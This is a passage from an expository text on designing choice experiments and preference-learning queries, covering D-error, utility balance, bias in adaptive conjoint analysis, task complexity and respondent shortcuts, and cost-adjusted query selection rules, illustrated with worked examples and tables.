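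Having few features helps because it leaves less room for the distance to vary, but two features are enough to produce a large trade-off, as with the trains. In the logit model, a single value of β fits all the questions only if the distance between options is about the same in each. Random questions about similar options may come close to this. The questions selected by a learner that searches a large pool for the highest information gain do not, because the logit model gives high scores to questions with large differences that cancel out. A good fit to random questions is therefore weak evidence that the model will predict answers to the questions the learner selects, unless the learner's acquisition function lets the noise grow with the distance between options.

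## Utility balance in the design of choice experiments

Economists and market researchers usually write all their questions before the survey begins. Their standard method is the discrete choice experiment, a survey in which people make a series of hypothetical choices between options described by a few attributes, such as price and quality. Each respondent answers some of the questions, and the researcher pools the answers to estimate the weight of each attribute.

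The set of questions is called the design. Bliemer and Rose, in *Designing and Conducting Stated Choice Experiments*, use the example of laptops with three levels each of processor, storage and price. This gives 27 possible laptops and 729 ways to fill the two places in a question. There are about 200 trillion ways to pick six of those questions, so the researcher needs a score for comparing designs.

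### Measuring a design by its D-error

If a researcher repeated a survey with new respondents, the estimated weights would differ each time. The covariance matrix describes this variation. For two weights, it contains the variance of each estimate and their covariance, which measures whether the two estimates tend to err in the same direction. The determinant of the matrix is the product of the variances minus the square of the covariance. Its square root is proportional to the area of the joint confidence region.

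The D-error is the determinant raised to the power 1/K, where K is the number of weights, and a lower value is better. Doubling the number of respondents halves the D-error, so a design with a 20% lower D-error reaches the same precision with 20% fewer respondents. The D-error depends on the attributes and their units, so it is useful only for comparing designs for the same survey.

Researchers can calculate the D-error before collecting any data, because the covariance matrix is approximately the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which extends the Fisher information of one answer to several weights. Suppose the first option's advantages on two attributes are x₁ and x₂, and respondents pick it with probability p. Under the logit model with β = 1, the question contributes

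p(1 − p) × [x₁², x₁x₂; x₁x₂, x₂²]

where the semicolon separates the two rows of the matrix. Adding up the contributions of all the questions gives the information from one respondent. The difficulty is that p depends on the weights, which the survey is supposed to find.

### Designing with a guess at the weights

Earlier designers avoided this problem by assuming that all the weights were zero. Every question is then a tie with p = 50%, and the D-error depends only on the attributes. Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The importance of utility balance in efficient choice designs*, showed that researchers can do better with a reasonable guess at the weights. The designs they found had more equal choice probabilities, and they added this property, utility balance, to three established principles:

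- Level balance means that each level of an attribute appears equally often.
- Orthogonality means that the levels of different attributes vary independently.
- Minimal overlap means that the options in a question share as few levels as possible.

Huber and Zwerina used two procedures to make designs more balanced. Swapping exchanges the levels of one attribute between the options in a single question. Relabelling changes which real level each code in the design stands for. If a design codes prices as 1, 2 and 3, the researcher can exchange the meanings of 1 and 3 throughout. Relabelling keeps the design orthogonal but changes the utilities of the options, and the researcher can try every relabelling and keep the best.

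They reported that these procedures reduced the number of respondents needed for a given precision by 10–50%. The savings were smaller but still substantial when the guess was wrong. In one example, 11 of 15 pairs were balanced after swapping and relabelling, compared with none in the orthogonal design. Efficiency rose by 33%, which corresponds to about a quarter fewer respondents.

### Two questions about hotel rooms

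A small design shows where the savings come from. Suppose hotel rooms have 2, 3 or 4 stars and cost £60, £80 or £100 a night. An extra star is worth one unit of utility to guests, and so is every £20 saved. Let x₁ be the first room's advantage in stars and x₂ its advantage in price, in steps of £20. The original design has two questions:

- Question 1 offers 4 stars for £80 or 2 stars for £100. The advantages are (2, 1), so the utility difference is 3 and 95% of guests pick the first room.
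- Question 2 offers 3 stars for £100 or 2 stars for £60. The advantages are (1, −2), so the utility difference is −1 and 73% of guests pick the second room.

Question 1 contributes 0.045 × [4, 2; 2, 1] and question 2 contributes 0.197 × [1, −2; −2, 4]. Their sum is [0.38, −0.30; −0.30, 0.83], which has a determinant of 0.22. The determinant of the covariance matrix is the reciprocal of that, 4.5, and the D-error is its square root, 2.12.

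Swapping the prices in question 1 gives guests a choice between 4 stars for £100 and 2 stars for £80. The advantages become (2, −1), and 73% of guests pick the first room. The question now contributes 0.197 × [4, −2; −2, 1]. The table compares the two designs with a third in which both questions are exact ties: 4 stars for £100 versus 2 stars for £60, and 3 stars for £80 versus 2 stars for £60.

| Design | Share picking the better room | Information matrix | D-error | D-error if both weights were zero |
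|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% and 73% | [0.38, −0.30; −0.30, 0.83] | 2.12 | 0.80 |
| After the swap | 73% and 73% | [0.98, −0.79; −0.79, 0.98] | 1.70 | 1.33 |
| Exact ties | 50% and 50% | [1.25, −1.25; −1.25, 1.25] | infinite | infinite |

The swap reduces the D-error by 20%. A researcher who assumed zero weights would have rejected it, because the original design, which is orthogonal, does better in the last column. But question 1 in the original design is nearly useless, because one room is both better and cheaper.

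With 100 guests, the swap reduces the standard error of the weight on stars from 0.19 to 0.17 but raises that of the weight on price from 0.13 to 0.17. It most improves the estimate of the ratio of the two weights, which is the value of a star in money. The true value is £20, and the standard error of the estimate falls from £3.30 to £2.10 because both questions now require guests to trade stars for money.

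When the options are exactly tied, guests split evenly on both questions. An even split is consistent with a star being worth £20, but the researcher cannot tell whether the weights are both 0.1 or both 10, because either pair would produce the same split. Perfect balance makes the information matrix singular in this way for any number of attributes. Bliemer and Rose point out that a design cannot be both orthogonal and perfectly balanced unless all the weights are zero.

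### Why the best questions are not ties

The determinant of the hotel design's information matrix is the product of two factors. The first is the product of p(1 − p) for the two questions, which rises from 0.009 in the original design to 0.039 after the swap and 0.063 with exact ties. The second depends only on the advantages in stars and price, and is larger when these advantages are larger and their pattern differs more between the questions. It falls from 25 to 9 to 0 across the same three designs. Utility balance increases the first factor but usually reduces the second.

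A researcher can also balance questions by making the options more alike, but this makes the estimates less precise. If we halve every difference in stars and price after the swap, the share of guests who pick the better room falls from 73% to 62%, and the D-error more than triples, from 1.70 to 5.67.

Kanninen (2002), in *Optimal Design for Multinomial Choice Experiments*, avoided this by using one attribute to control the choice probabilities while arranging the others much as in a standard design. Price can play this role because the researcher can set it to almost any value. Suppose that there are K weights, that every question has two options, and that the controlling attribute makes the utility difference u or −u in each question. If the advantages on the other attributes stay fixed in an orthogonal pattern, the determinant is proportional to

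[p(1 − p)]^K × u²

Each of the K questions contributes one factor of p(1 − p), and u² reflects how widely the controlling attribute varies. Setting the derivative to zero gives u(2p − 1) = 2/K, which has these solutions:

| Number of weights | Best split between the two options |
|---|---|
| 2 | 82% / 18% |
| 3 | 77% / 23% |
| 4 | 74% / 26% |
| 6 | 70% / 30% |
| 8 | 67% / 33% |

For K = 1, the formula gives the 92% found earlier for measuring a single weight. The best split moves closer to 50/50 as the number of weights grows, because p(1 − p) then appears more times in the formula while u² still appears only once. Surveys with many attributes therefore benefit from fairly balanced questions, but even with eight weights the best split is not exactly 50/50.

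For the hotel rooms, both questions would compare a 4-star room with a 2-star room. The 4-star room would cost £9 more in one question and £71 more in the other. The D-error would fall to 1.12, a third lower than after the swap, but the £71 price gap is wider than the original range of prices allows.

As in the earlier design for two unknowns, the best questions have smaller utility differences when guests answer more reliably. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, similarly prove that the best two-option questions are more balanced when respondents are more accurate. They measure precision by the sum of the variances rather than the determinant.

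### Balancing questions on earlier answers

Hauser and Toubia mainly study adaptive conjoint analysis (ACA), a program that balances questions separately for each respondent. Market researchers use conjoint analysis to estimate the value of a product's features from judgements about whole products. ACA accounted for 37% of the sales of its developer, Sawtooth Software, in 2001. Respondents first rate the features, then see pairs of products and state on a numerical scale how much they prefer one to the other. After each answer, the program re-estimates the feature weights and searches for a pair with nearly equal estimated utilities.

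Utility balance is a poor rule for ratings, even apart from the adaptation. Under the usual assumption that a rating is equally noisy whatever the utility difference, the information from a question has no factor of p(1 − p), so balance has no statistical benefit to offset its drawback. If guests rated the hotel rooms, the swap would raise the D-error by two-thirds. In Hauser and Toubia's simulations, ACA's questions were 26.5% less efficient than a fixed orthogonal design.

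Adapting questions to earlier answers adds a bias. Suppose a pocket on a laptop bag is worth 20 points to a respondent and a handle is worth 10. The program first asks how much the respondent prefers a bag with only the pocket to one with only the handle. The true answer is 10 points, but the response is off by +15 or −15 with equal probability. The program then asks about the feature that seems less valuable, because a bag with that feature is closer in utility to a plain bag. For simplicity, assume this second answer contains no error.

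- If the first error is +15, the respondent reports a difference of 25. The handle seems less valuable, and the second answer correctly puts it at 10. The program adds 25 and estimates the pocket at 35.
- If the first error is −15, the respondent reports a difference of −5. The pocket seems less valuable, and the second answer correctly puts it at 20. The program adds 5 and estimates the handle at 25.

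The average estimate is 27.5 for the pocket and 17.5 for the handle. Both are 7.5 points too high, which is 38% of the pocket's true value and 75% of the handle's. If the program had always asked about the handle second, the errors would have cancelled out.

Hauser and Toubia prove that in this two-feature problem the estimates are always biased upwards, and proportionally more for the smaller weight. They compare the cause to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the value of the prize the most. When a program searches many pairs for the smallest estimated utility difference, it tends to find one whose difference it has underestimated. The respondent's answer is then larger than predicted on average, so the program raises its estimates.

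Their simulations support this explanation. The average bias was 4.2 points with ACA's rule but close to zero when the program picked questions without regard to utility balance. It also disappeared when the researchers kept the same balanced questions but replaced the simulated response errors with new ones. The bias therefore comes from using the same errors to choose the questions and to estimate the weights. It increased over roughly the first 20 questions, about the number that Sawtooth recommended.

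### How much the bias matters

In one simulation, 1,000 respondents with identical preferences each answered 20 questions about a laptop bag. The estimated weight was 18% too high for the least valuable feature and 12% too high for the most valuable one. Willingness to pay depends on the ratio of a feature's weight to the weight on price, so a bias that inflated all the weights equally would cancel out. But the price weight was among the smaller ones and was inflated by 18%, which made the other features look less valuable in money. Customers would have paid $150 for the most valuable feature, but the estimate was $142. A manufacturer that could add the feature for $145 would wrongly have left it out.

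Evidence from real respondents is less clear. Toubia and colleagues collected data from 80 people who answered ACA's questions and 88 others who answered a fixed orthogonal set. The estimated weights were on average 42% larger with ACA, and the estimated value of a handle was $28 rather than $16. But the two groups may have had different preferences, and their answers were noisy. Response error was also 16% larger with ACA's questions, so the data don't support the idea that balanced pairs make people answer more carefully. Hauser and Toubia conclude that the bias is real but about as large as ordinary response error, and that it matters only for decisions that depend closely on the estimates.

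Pooling answers from different people can produce a bias in the opposite direction, even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose half of the respondents value a pocket at 20 and a handle at 10, and the other half value them the other way round. The program first asks each person to compare the two features, and these answers average out to no difference. It then asks directly about the feature that person values less, so every answer is 10. A pooled regression therefore gives both features a value of 10, although the true averages are 15. In a more realistic simulation, the pooled estimates were 41% lower than those from an orthogonal design.

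### Does a Bayesian learner have this problem?

*Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* (2007) argues that an analyst can ignore how the questions were chosen if the analysis depends on the data only through the likelihood, which is the probability of the answers under each possible set of weights. Bayesian analysis meets this condition. In the laptop-bag example, the program chose the second question based on the first answer, which the analyst also has. Given that answer, the program would have chosen the same question whatever the true weights were. The choice therefore multiplies the likelihood of every set of weights by the same factor, which cancels in Bayes' rule.

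Both arguments can be right, because the bias is an average over many hypothetical surveys of a person with fixed weights, whereas a posterior depends only on the answers from one survey and the analyst's prior beliefs. A Bayesian analyst who already thought high values unlikely would respond to an estimate of 35 for the pocket by choosing a lower value.

The analysis must include every answer that influenced the choice of questions. ACA uses the initial ratings to pick its pairs, so analyzing the pairs alone is not enough. This may be why Hauser and Toubia still found population averages that were too low in a simulation with hierarchical Bayes, a method that pulls each person's estimates towards the group average. The robot learners described earlier update on all the answers they use to select questions, so selection does not in itself distort their posteriors if the noise model is right.

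Hauser and Toubia also tested an adaptive "polyhedral" method that asks respondents to choose rather than rate. It selects questions that quickly shrink the set of weights compatible with the answers so far. Its pattern of errors across small and large weights did not differ significantly from that of an orthogonal design, and its efficiency was 3% higher. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) later developed a Bayesian version that allows for response errors.

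### What designers recommend

Bliemer and Rose recommend minimising the D-error in most cases and letting that calculation determine the degree of utility balance. They suggest a pilot study with about a tenth of the planned sample. The pilot design can assume zero weights, and the pilot's estimates then serve as guesses for the weights in the main design. In the laptop example, the best orthogonal design has a D-error of 0.0287 under zero weights, but in two of its nine questions one laptop is better in every respect. A computer search that excluded such questions and let some levels appear more often than others found a design with a D-error of 0.0225. This design mostly uses extreme levels of storage and price.

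A bad guess can make a design worse. If a star is really worth 2 units to hotel guests and £20 only 0.5, the swap raises the D-error from 4.3 to 4.5. Bliemer and Rose therefore advise researchers who are unsure to use guesses of zero or close to it. *Designing Conjoint Choice Experiments Using Managers' Prior Beliefs* (Sándor and Wedel, 2001) instead proposes optimising the design over a distribution of plausible weights, based on what managers believed and how sure they were. Bliemer and Rose consider even random questions adequate with more than about 1,000 respondents, because the variety of questions makes up for the low information in each.

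*Issues in the Design of Discrete Choice Experiments*, a summary of a 2018 symposium on health surveys, reports that choosing questions separately for each respondent to minimise the D-error improved efficiency in simulations. The gain was about 25% over a design based on a distribution of weights and 40% over a nearly orthogonal one. A few adaptive questions at the end of the survey provided most of this gain. The summary describes the approach as promising for very small samples but not yet well established.

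It also advises designers to consider how accurately people can answer, which the D-error does not measure. Designers can make questions easier by giving the options the same level on some attributes. This reduces the information that the formula predicts, but the estimates can still be precise enough with a large sample.

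## What task complexity does to survey respondents

Designers usually calculate the D-error with the same β for every question. If people find some questions harder, β is lower for those questions, and the answers provide less information than the formula predicts. The information in an answer is proportional to β² if the choice probabilities stay the same, so halving β leaves a quarter of the information. To allow for this, a researcher needs to measure how complex each question is and estimate how β changes with complexity.

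### Measuring complexity

Researchers have no common definition of task complexity, as Contu points out in a doctoral thesis. Many simply count things. Chung, Boyer and Han (2011), in *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?*, relate β to the number of options in each question and the number of questions in the survey. DeShazo and Fermo (2002), in *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods*, used five measures of a question's structure, which Danthurebandara, Yu and Vandebroek list in *Effect of choice complexity on design efficiency in conjoint choice experiments*:

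- the number of options
- the number of attributes
- how much the attribute levels vary between options
- how much the levels vary within each option, on average
- how far the options differ in this internal variation

A flat that is cheap but noisy and far from work has a lot of internal variation, because its attributes range from very good to very bad.

Swait and Adamowicz (1999), in *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, argue that each such measure captures only one component of complexity. They propose a single measure, the entropy of the predicted answer:

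H = −(Q₁ ln Q₁ + Q₂ ln Q₂ + …)

Here Q₁ is the predicted share of people who pick the first option, Q₂ the share who pick the second, and so on. This is the entropy from the earlier sections with natural logarithms, so one unit equals 1.44 bits. Two equally popular options have an entropy of 0.69, three have 1.10, and six have 1.79.

Swait and Adamowicz then let β depend on the entropy:

β = exp(θ₁H + θ₂H²)

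The model first calculates the utilities from the weights and converts them into the shares Q using β = 1. The entropy of these shares determines a new β, which the logit formula uses to give the final choice probabilities. The researcher estimates θ₁, θ₂ and the weights together. If θ₁ and θ₂ are both zero, β is always 1 and the model is the ordinary logit. The squared term allows β to fall and then rise again as entropy increases.

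Entropy measures how many options there are and how close they are in utility. With two options, it depends only on the utility difference. The two earlier questions about flats therefore have the same entropy, although weighing four differences is harder than comparing two rents.

### Entropy and noise in ten datasets

Swait and Adamowicz expected the noise to be greatest at intermediate levels of entropy. Obvious questions take little effort, but some people will not make the effort that harder ones require. The researchers expected the noise to fall again when the options are almost equally good, because the utilities are similar.

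They tested this on ten datasets with between 567 and 13,955 choices each. Four recorded real decisions, such as yoghurt purchases and how people commuted in São Paulo. The other six were surveys about flats, orange juice, campsites and places to hunt moose. Letting β vary with entropy significantly improved the fit in eight of the ten. The noise peaked at intermediate entropy in four of these and fell steadily as entropy rose in the other four.

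The effect varied greatly between surveys. In one about orange juice, where β is 1 for a question with an obvious answer, the estimates imply a β of 0.42 at an entropy of 0.5, 0.77 at 1 and 1.8 at 1.25. Allowing for this raised the average probability that the model gave to the observed choices by about 4%. In the largest survey, on campsites, the improvement was about 0.04%, which was statistically significant only because the sample was so large.

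A high β near a tie means that people respond more strongly to small utility differences than a single β for all the questions would predict. They still make many errors there. With a β of 1.8 and a utility difference of 0.1, a respondent picks the better of two options only 54% of the time.

One possible reason is that people try harder when a choice looks difficult. But the pattern could also appear if β never changed, because the model uses the same weights for everyone. Suppose half of the respondents have a weight of 1 on an attribute and half have a weight of 3. When the options differ by 0.1 on this attribute, the pooled choices match those of a single person with a weight of 2.0. When the options differ by 3, they match a weight of only 1.2, because the few errors come mostly from people with the lower weight. Fitting one weight to everyone would therefore make people seem more reliable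 on near ties than on easy questions. Swait and Adamowicz acknowledge that differences in taste might explain part of their result.

### Other measures of difficulty

The pattern is simpler when complexity is measured by the number of attributes that vary between the options, as Mazzotta and Opaluch did in 1995. Swait and Adamowicz report that noise in that study increased with this number. This is compatible with the entropy results because the two measures describe different things. Two flats that differ only by £1 in rent have nearly the highest possible entropy but take little effort to compare.

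*Stated Choice design comparison in a developing country* (Iles and Rose, 2013) cites a 2008 finding by Louviere and colleagues that people answered more noisily when a design was statistically more efficient. It also cites a 2011 finding by Bliemer and Rose that efficient designs gave smaller standard errors than orthogonal ones. These findings can both be true, because a more efficient design can gain more information than it loses to noisier answers. For example, a new design that would double the information at a constant β still yields about 28% more if it lowers β by 20%.

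Researchers can also ask people how hard they found each question. *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks*, an unfinished study, did this after every choice in a survey about health risks. The usual measures of complexity did not fully explain the ratings. Difficulty also depended on how the complexity of the attributes interacted with the options' similarity in utility and the limits on respondents' mental resources. A formula that uses only the question's attributes would miss the effect of those limits.

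### People who choose on one attribute

Difficult questions can change how respondents decide, as well as lowering β, the only effect considered so far. For example, a respondent might look only at the price. *Choice Task Complexity and Decision Strategy Selection* criticises standard models for assuming that respondents use all the information, maximise utility and never tire.

Jonker, Donkers and colleagues argue in *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity* (2018) that more efficient designs encourage such shortcuts. They cite, among other evidence, an experiment on end-of-life care in which the same 525 people answered questions from two designs. Each question offered two care plans described by seven attributes.

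The more efficient design used only the top and bottom levels of every attribute, and respondents answered eight questions. It has the lowest possible D-error if all the weights are zero, because the plans differ as much as possible on every attribute. Respondents therefore always have seven differences to weigh. The less efficient design used four levels for six of the attributes and required fewer trade-offs at once. Each respondent answered four of its 32 questions.

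Sixty per cent of respondents answered all eight questions in the efficient design as if they were looking at a single attribute. Someone answering at random would match one of the seven attributes throughout only about 5% of the time. Most of the respondents who had seemed to look at a single attribute always picked the cheapest plan. A third of the single-attribute group, or 20% of the whole sample, traded one attribute against another at least once when they answered the less efficient questions.

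The researchers also found two groups with different preferences among respondents whose answers did not fit a simple rule. One group cared more about the quality of care than its cost and preferred to die in an institution rather than at home. The efficient design gave smaller estimated weights, which could mean weaker preferences or noisier answers.

The researchers conclude that many people switched from a shortcut to weighing several attributes, but some of the switching could have a different explanation. Suppose the full range of prices is worth 6 units of utility to someone, while the other six attributes together are worth at most 5. This person weighs everything but still picks the cheapest plan whenever the prices are at opposite extremes. With four evenly spaced prices, neighbouring levels differ by a third of the range, or 2 units, so better care can outweigh the extra cost. The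 person's answers then look like a change of rule, although their preferences and method have stayed the same. But the experiment may also have missed some people who would have switched in a longer survey, because four questions give few opportunities to reveal a trade-off.

Iles and Rose note a similar ambiguity when respondents report that they ignored an attribute. People may have ignored it to save effort, but in many cases the most likely reason is that they do not care about it. An estimated weight of zero would then be right, because the attribute has no effect on their utility.

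### Why shortcuts bias the estimates

A larger sample can make up for random errors when respondents weigh all the attributes, but when they use shortcuts, it gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value.

For example, suppose everyone in a survey about care plans gets one unit of utility from each step of quality and from each £100 saved. The survey has two questions. In question A, one plan is £100 cheaper but two steps worse in quality. In question B, one plan is £200 cheaper but one step worse. The table gives the estimates from an ordinary logit model fitted to a very large sample.

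| How people answer | Pick the cheaper plan in A | Pick the cheaper plan in B | Weight on £100 | Weight on quality | Estimated value of a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weigh both attributes | 27% | 73% | 1 | 1 | £100 |
| Half answer at random | 38% | 62% | 0.47 | 0.47 | £100 |
| Half always pick the cheaper plan | 63% | 87% | 1.06 | 0.25 | £24 |

Random answers shrink the estimated weights on price and quality by the same factor, so the estimated monetary value of quality stays correct. But when half of the respondents look only at price, that estimate falls by three-quarters. A health service that relied on the lower estimate would reject improvements that everyone in the survey considers worth paying for.

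Noise can also cause bias if it varies between questions. Suppose both true weights are 1, but people find prices confusing, so β is 0.5 in questions about price alone and 1 in questions about quality alone. A model with a single β would estimate the price weight as 0.5, and quality would seem to be worth twice as much money as it is. In a linear regression, uneven noise affects only the precision of the estimates. Swait and Adamowicz point out that in logit models it also biases the weights.

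How respondents simplify can also depend on where an attribute appears in the list. In the experiment by Jonker and colleagues described below, respondents gave more weight to the first and last attributes when all the attributes could vary.

### Attribute overlap and colour

One remedy is attribute overlap, in which the options in a question share the same level on some attributes, though the survey as a whole still covers every attribute. Removing attributes from the survey is riskier, since *Effects of Stated Choice Design Dimensions on Model Estimates* (2010) reports concerns that too simple a design leaves out things that matter to people's decisions.

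To test overlap, Jonker and colleagues randomly assigned 3,320 Dutch adults from a commercial online panel to one of five versions of a survey. Participants picked the better health state in each of 21 pairs. Five attributes, such as mobility and pain, described each state. In the versions with overlap, the two states had the same level on three of the five attributes. Some versions used darker shades of purple for worse health, and another highlighted the attributes that differed.

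| Version | Dropped out during the questions | Relative β | "I could easily choose" (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap, no colour | 13.7% | 0.75 | 3.9 |
| No overlap, shades of purple | 9.8% | 0.76 | 4.1 |
| Overlap, no colour | 9.6% | 1.00 | 4.4 |
| Overlap, differences highlighted | 8.2% | 1.23 | 4.2 |
| Overlap, shades of purple | 7.3% | 1.25 | 4.4 |

Overlap alone raised β by a third and reduced the dropout rate by about 30%. Colour alone kept more people in the survey but did not make their answers more consistent. Together, overlap and shades of purple raised β by two-thirds and nearly halved the dropout rate.

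Random assignment made the groups' preferences similar on average, so β could be compared between the versions. The main model assumed that the versions did not change those preferences. The effect on the first and last attributes shows that this was not quite true, but relaxing the assumption made almost no difference to the comparison of β.

A higher β does not always make up for asking about fewer attributes at a time. When three of the five attributes overlap, each attribute varies in 40% of the questions on average. If the differences in the remaining attributes and the choice probabilities stayed the same, the information about each weight would fall to 40% of the original. The increase in β from overlap alone would bring it back to 71%, and the increase from overlap combined with shades of purple would bring it to 111%. This calculation is rough because changing the design also changes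 the choice probabilities. Jonker and colleagues suspect that overlapping three attributes was more than the optimum for precision.

Dropout can also distort the results. In the version without overlap or colour, 55% of those who dropped out had a low level of education, compared with 32% of those who finished. The researchers limited this problem by recruiting until they had filled quotas for age, sex and education, but people who drop out may still have different preferences from people of the same age, sex and education who finish.

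Respondents showed no sign of fatigue over the 21 comparisons in any version, though breaks for background questions after the seventh and fourteenth may have helped. Without overlap, people answered the first three comparisons less consistently than the rest, which suggests that they were still learning the task.

### Partial profiles

In a partial profile design, some attributes in every question are the same for all the options. Kessels, Jones and Goos (2012) recommend this design in *A comparison of partial profile designs for discrete choice experiments*, mainly because it limits shortcuts. If prices always differ, a respondent who always picks the cheapest plan reveals nothing about how they value the other attributes. When the prices are the same, this respondent has to decide on some other basis.

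Kessels and colleagues describe a survey that asked users of JMP, a statistics program, about the appearance of its graphs. Each person compared 15 pairs of graphs, and the graphs in each pair differed on three of seven attributes, such as the background colour and the border. The designers chose which attributes to vary by starting from a balanced incomplete block design. For seven questions, this design varies each attribute three times and each of the 21 pairs of attributes together exactly once. The full survey had 120 questions, which cannot be perfectly balanced because 120 questions with three varying attributes each give a total of 360, which is not divisible by seven. A computer search found the closest approximation.

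If every respondent weighs all the attributes, partial profiles give less precise estimates than designs in which every attribute varies. Researchers also disagree about how many attributes people can handle. Kessels and colleagues cite several authors who put the limit at roughly four to seven. Louviere and colleagues object that shoppers face far more information in a supermarket's cereal aisle and choose without much stress. But shoppers can also choose easily by buying their usual brand, so an easy choice isn't evidence that people weigh many attributes.

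Partial profiles cannot fully correct for people who put price first whenever it varies. Questions with equal prices show how these people value the other attributes relative to one another. But when prices differ, they still pick the cheaper option, so the estimated monetary value of quality remains too low. Correcting this estimate requires the simpler questions to lead people to stop using the shortcut, as some respondents in the end-of-life survey may have done.

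### Designs that let the noise vary

A researcher who knows how β changes with entropy can include this relationship in the D-error and search for the design with the lowest D-error. Danthurebandara and colleagues did this using Swait and Adamowicz's formula, and compared the resulting designs with designs that assumed a constant β. They simulated eight scenarios, four with 15 questions of two options each and four with six questions of three options each. In each scenario, they drew 120 sets of true parameters and simulated the answers of 100 respondents to both designs. They fitted the model with varying β to all the answers.

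The new designs reduced the estimation error by 20–36%, including errors in θ₁ and θ₂, which the older designs were not meant to estimate. For the preference weights alone, the reduction was 35–40% in the scenarios with three options. Since errors shrink as 1/√n, a researcher using the older design would need more than twice as many respondents to estimate those weights as accurately.

These gains do not come from asking easier questions. In the scenarios with three options, the average parameter values imply that β is about 2.6 or 4.2 times as high at an exact three-way tie as for an obvious choice. If people really answered this way, designers would have a reason to use more near ties. But if differences in taste produced the pattern in the original data, the designs would rely on an increase in reliability that does not exist.

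The researchers also tried a version in which noise grows steadily with entropy, with β = exp(−H), so β is a third as large for a three-way tie as for an obvious question. When simulated respondents answered this way, designs based on the more flexible formula with H² were on average 16% less accurate than designs that assumed the right shape. Assuming steady growth when the true squared effect was large reduced accuracy more, so Danthurebandara and colleagues recommend the flexible formula. All the simulated respondents weighed every attribute and finished the survey, so the results don't cover shortcuts or dropouts.

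### Difficult for whom?

The same design can be hard for one group and easy for another, partly because people have different weights. In the earlier train example, the question about a £6 saving has an entropy of 0.69 for the traveller who is indifferent and 0.47 for the one who cares twice as much about money. A researcher who calculates entropy from the average weights will treat the question as equally complex for both.

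People also differ in how well they can read and compare descriptions. Iles and Rose asked 622 people in four villages in Uttar Pradesh, north India, which doctor they would visit for a fever. About 53% of the respondents were illiterate. To keep the questions manageable, the researchers used only four attributes, with two or three levels each, and illustrated every level with a picture.

They also proposed checking how shortcuts affect a design by removing the attributes that a respondent ignored and counting the questions in which one option then dominates. For example, if one doctor is cheaper and another is closer, a respondent who ignores distance faces no trade-off. A design that seems to force everyone to make trade-offs may therefore contain many obvious questions for people who ignore attributes.

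Dropout also depends on the setting. In Jonker and colleagues' survey, 7.3% of respondents dropped out when the questions used overlap and shades of purple. They compare this with 1% in an earlier survey that used the same two features and had 28 questions. That survey used a scientific panel rather than a commercial one, and they suspect its members were more motivated, perhaps because they each received several euros rather than less than one.

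In *The Self Selection of Complexity in Choice Experiments*, Burton and Rigby (2012) asked respondents some initial questions, then let them choose whether to see three, four or six options at a time. 30% chose six, and the people who had answered the initial questions most consistently were the most likely to do so. Burton and Rigby suggest that researchers could use this choice to match people to questions, since respondents know more about their own ability and commitment than the researcher does. However, a researcher cannot measure the effect of complexity by comparing these groups. The people who chose six options were more consistent to begin with, so the larger questions would seem easier than they are.

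## Query selection rules that account for difficulty

Information gain already gives a low score to any question on which the noise model predicts unreliable answers. But it ignores how much time and effort an answer takes, and with the logit model it overrates questions with large trade-offs. The table lists several ways to change the selection rule. G stands for a question's information gain, and the last column shows what the learner needs besides a posterior and an ordinary noise model.

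| Rule | Score | Extra input |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract a cost | G − cost | A cost for each question, in bits |
| Information per second | G ÷ expected response time | A forecast of response times |
| Extra weight on the respondent's uncertainty | H(answer) − λ × average H(answer given w), with λ above 1 | A value for λ |
| Filter | G or a similar score, but only for pairs that pass the filter | A prediction of which pairs the respondent can tell apart |
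| Distance-dependent noise | G, calculated with errors that depend on the distance between the options | A distance, and a formula for its effect on errors |

### Subtracting a cost

In their 2019 paper, Bıyık and colleagues suggest that the cost could represent the respondent's time, the number of similar questions the person has already seen, or how hard the question is to interpret. Since the learner subtracts the cost from information gain measured in bits, the designer has to decide how many bits each second of the respondent's time is worth.

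Their experiments use a cost that favours questions whose options differ mainly in one feature:

cost = ε − (largest feature difference) + (second-largest feature difference)

Both differences are absolute values. The constant ε is the same for every question, so it affects when the learner stops but not which question it picks. Suppose one pair of robot movements differs by 2 units in speed and 0.3 in height, while another differs by 2 in speed and 1.8 in height. The costs are ε − 1.7 and ε − 0.2, so the pair that differs mainly in speed has an advantage of 1.5. This is more than the 1 bit of information that a choice between two options can provide, so the learner would pick this pair even if the answer were already certain. A designer can prevent this by multiplying the feature differences by a small number.

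Judging by Shubatt and Yang's phone-plan experiment, questions whose options differ in only one feature should be easy, because respondents have no trade-offs to weigh. For the same reason, the answers reveal little about trade-offs. If one question varies only a flat's rent and another varies only its noise level, the learner can estimate how much rent a quiet flat is worth only from how often the respondent makes mistakes on each. That estimate depends entirely on the model of respondent error.

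Bıyık and colleagues set ε using 100 simulated users and tested the stopping rule on 100 others. In all four tasks, the learner stopped near the point where total information minus total cost was highest. The simulated users followed the noise model the learner assumed. The user study included no cost, so it provides no evidence on whether people find the one-feature questions easier.

The paper also claims to prove that a learner should stop as soon as no single question is worth its cost. Like the claimed guarantee for information gain, the proof does not cover questions chosen based on earlier answers. Suppose every question costs 0.85 bits, and a user belongs to one of four equally likely types. Question X separates types 1 and 2 from types 3 and 4, and users answer it correctly 97% of the time. Question Y identifies type 1 and question Z identifies type 3, and users always answer both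 correctly. Each question on its own provides 0.81 bits, so a learner following the rule stops before asking anything. But a learner that asks X, then Y or Z depending on the answer, gains about 1.80 bits at a cost of 1.70.

### Information per second

Suppose question A provides 0.73 bits and takes 12 seconds to answer, while question B provides 0.32 bits and takes 4 seconds. A learner that maximizes information gain chooses A. A learner that maximizes information per second chooses B, because B provides 0.080 bits per second and A only 0.061. If the learner instead subtracts a penalty for each second, its choice depends on the size of the penalty.

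| Price of one second | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.32 | A |
| 0.05 bits | 0.13 | 0.12 | A |
| 0.06 bits | 0.01 | 0.08 | B |
| 0.08 bits | −0.23 | 0 | B |

The subtraction rule's choice changes at a penalty of about 0.051 bits. When the penalty equals the highest available rate, here 0.08 bits, the subtraction rule always selects the same question as the division rule.

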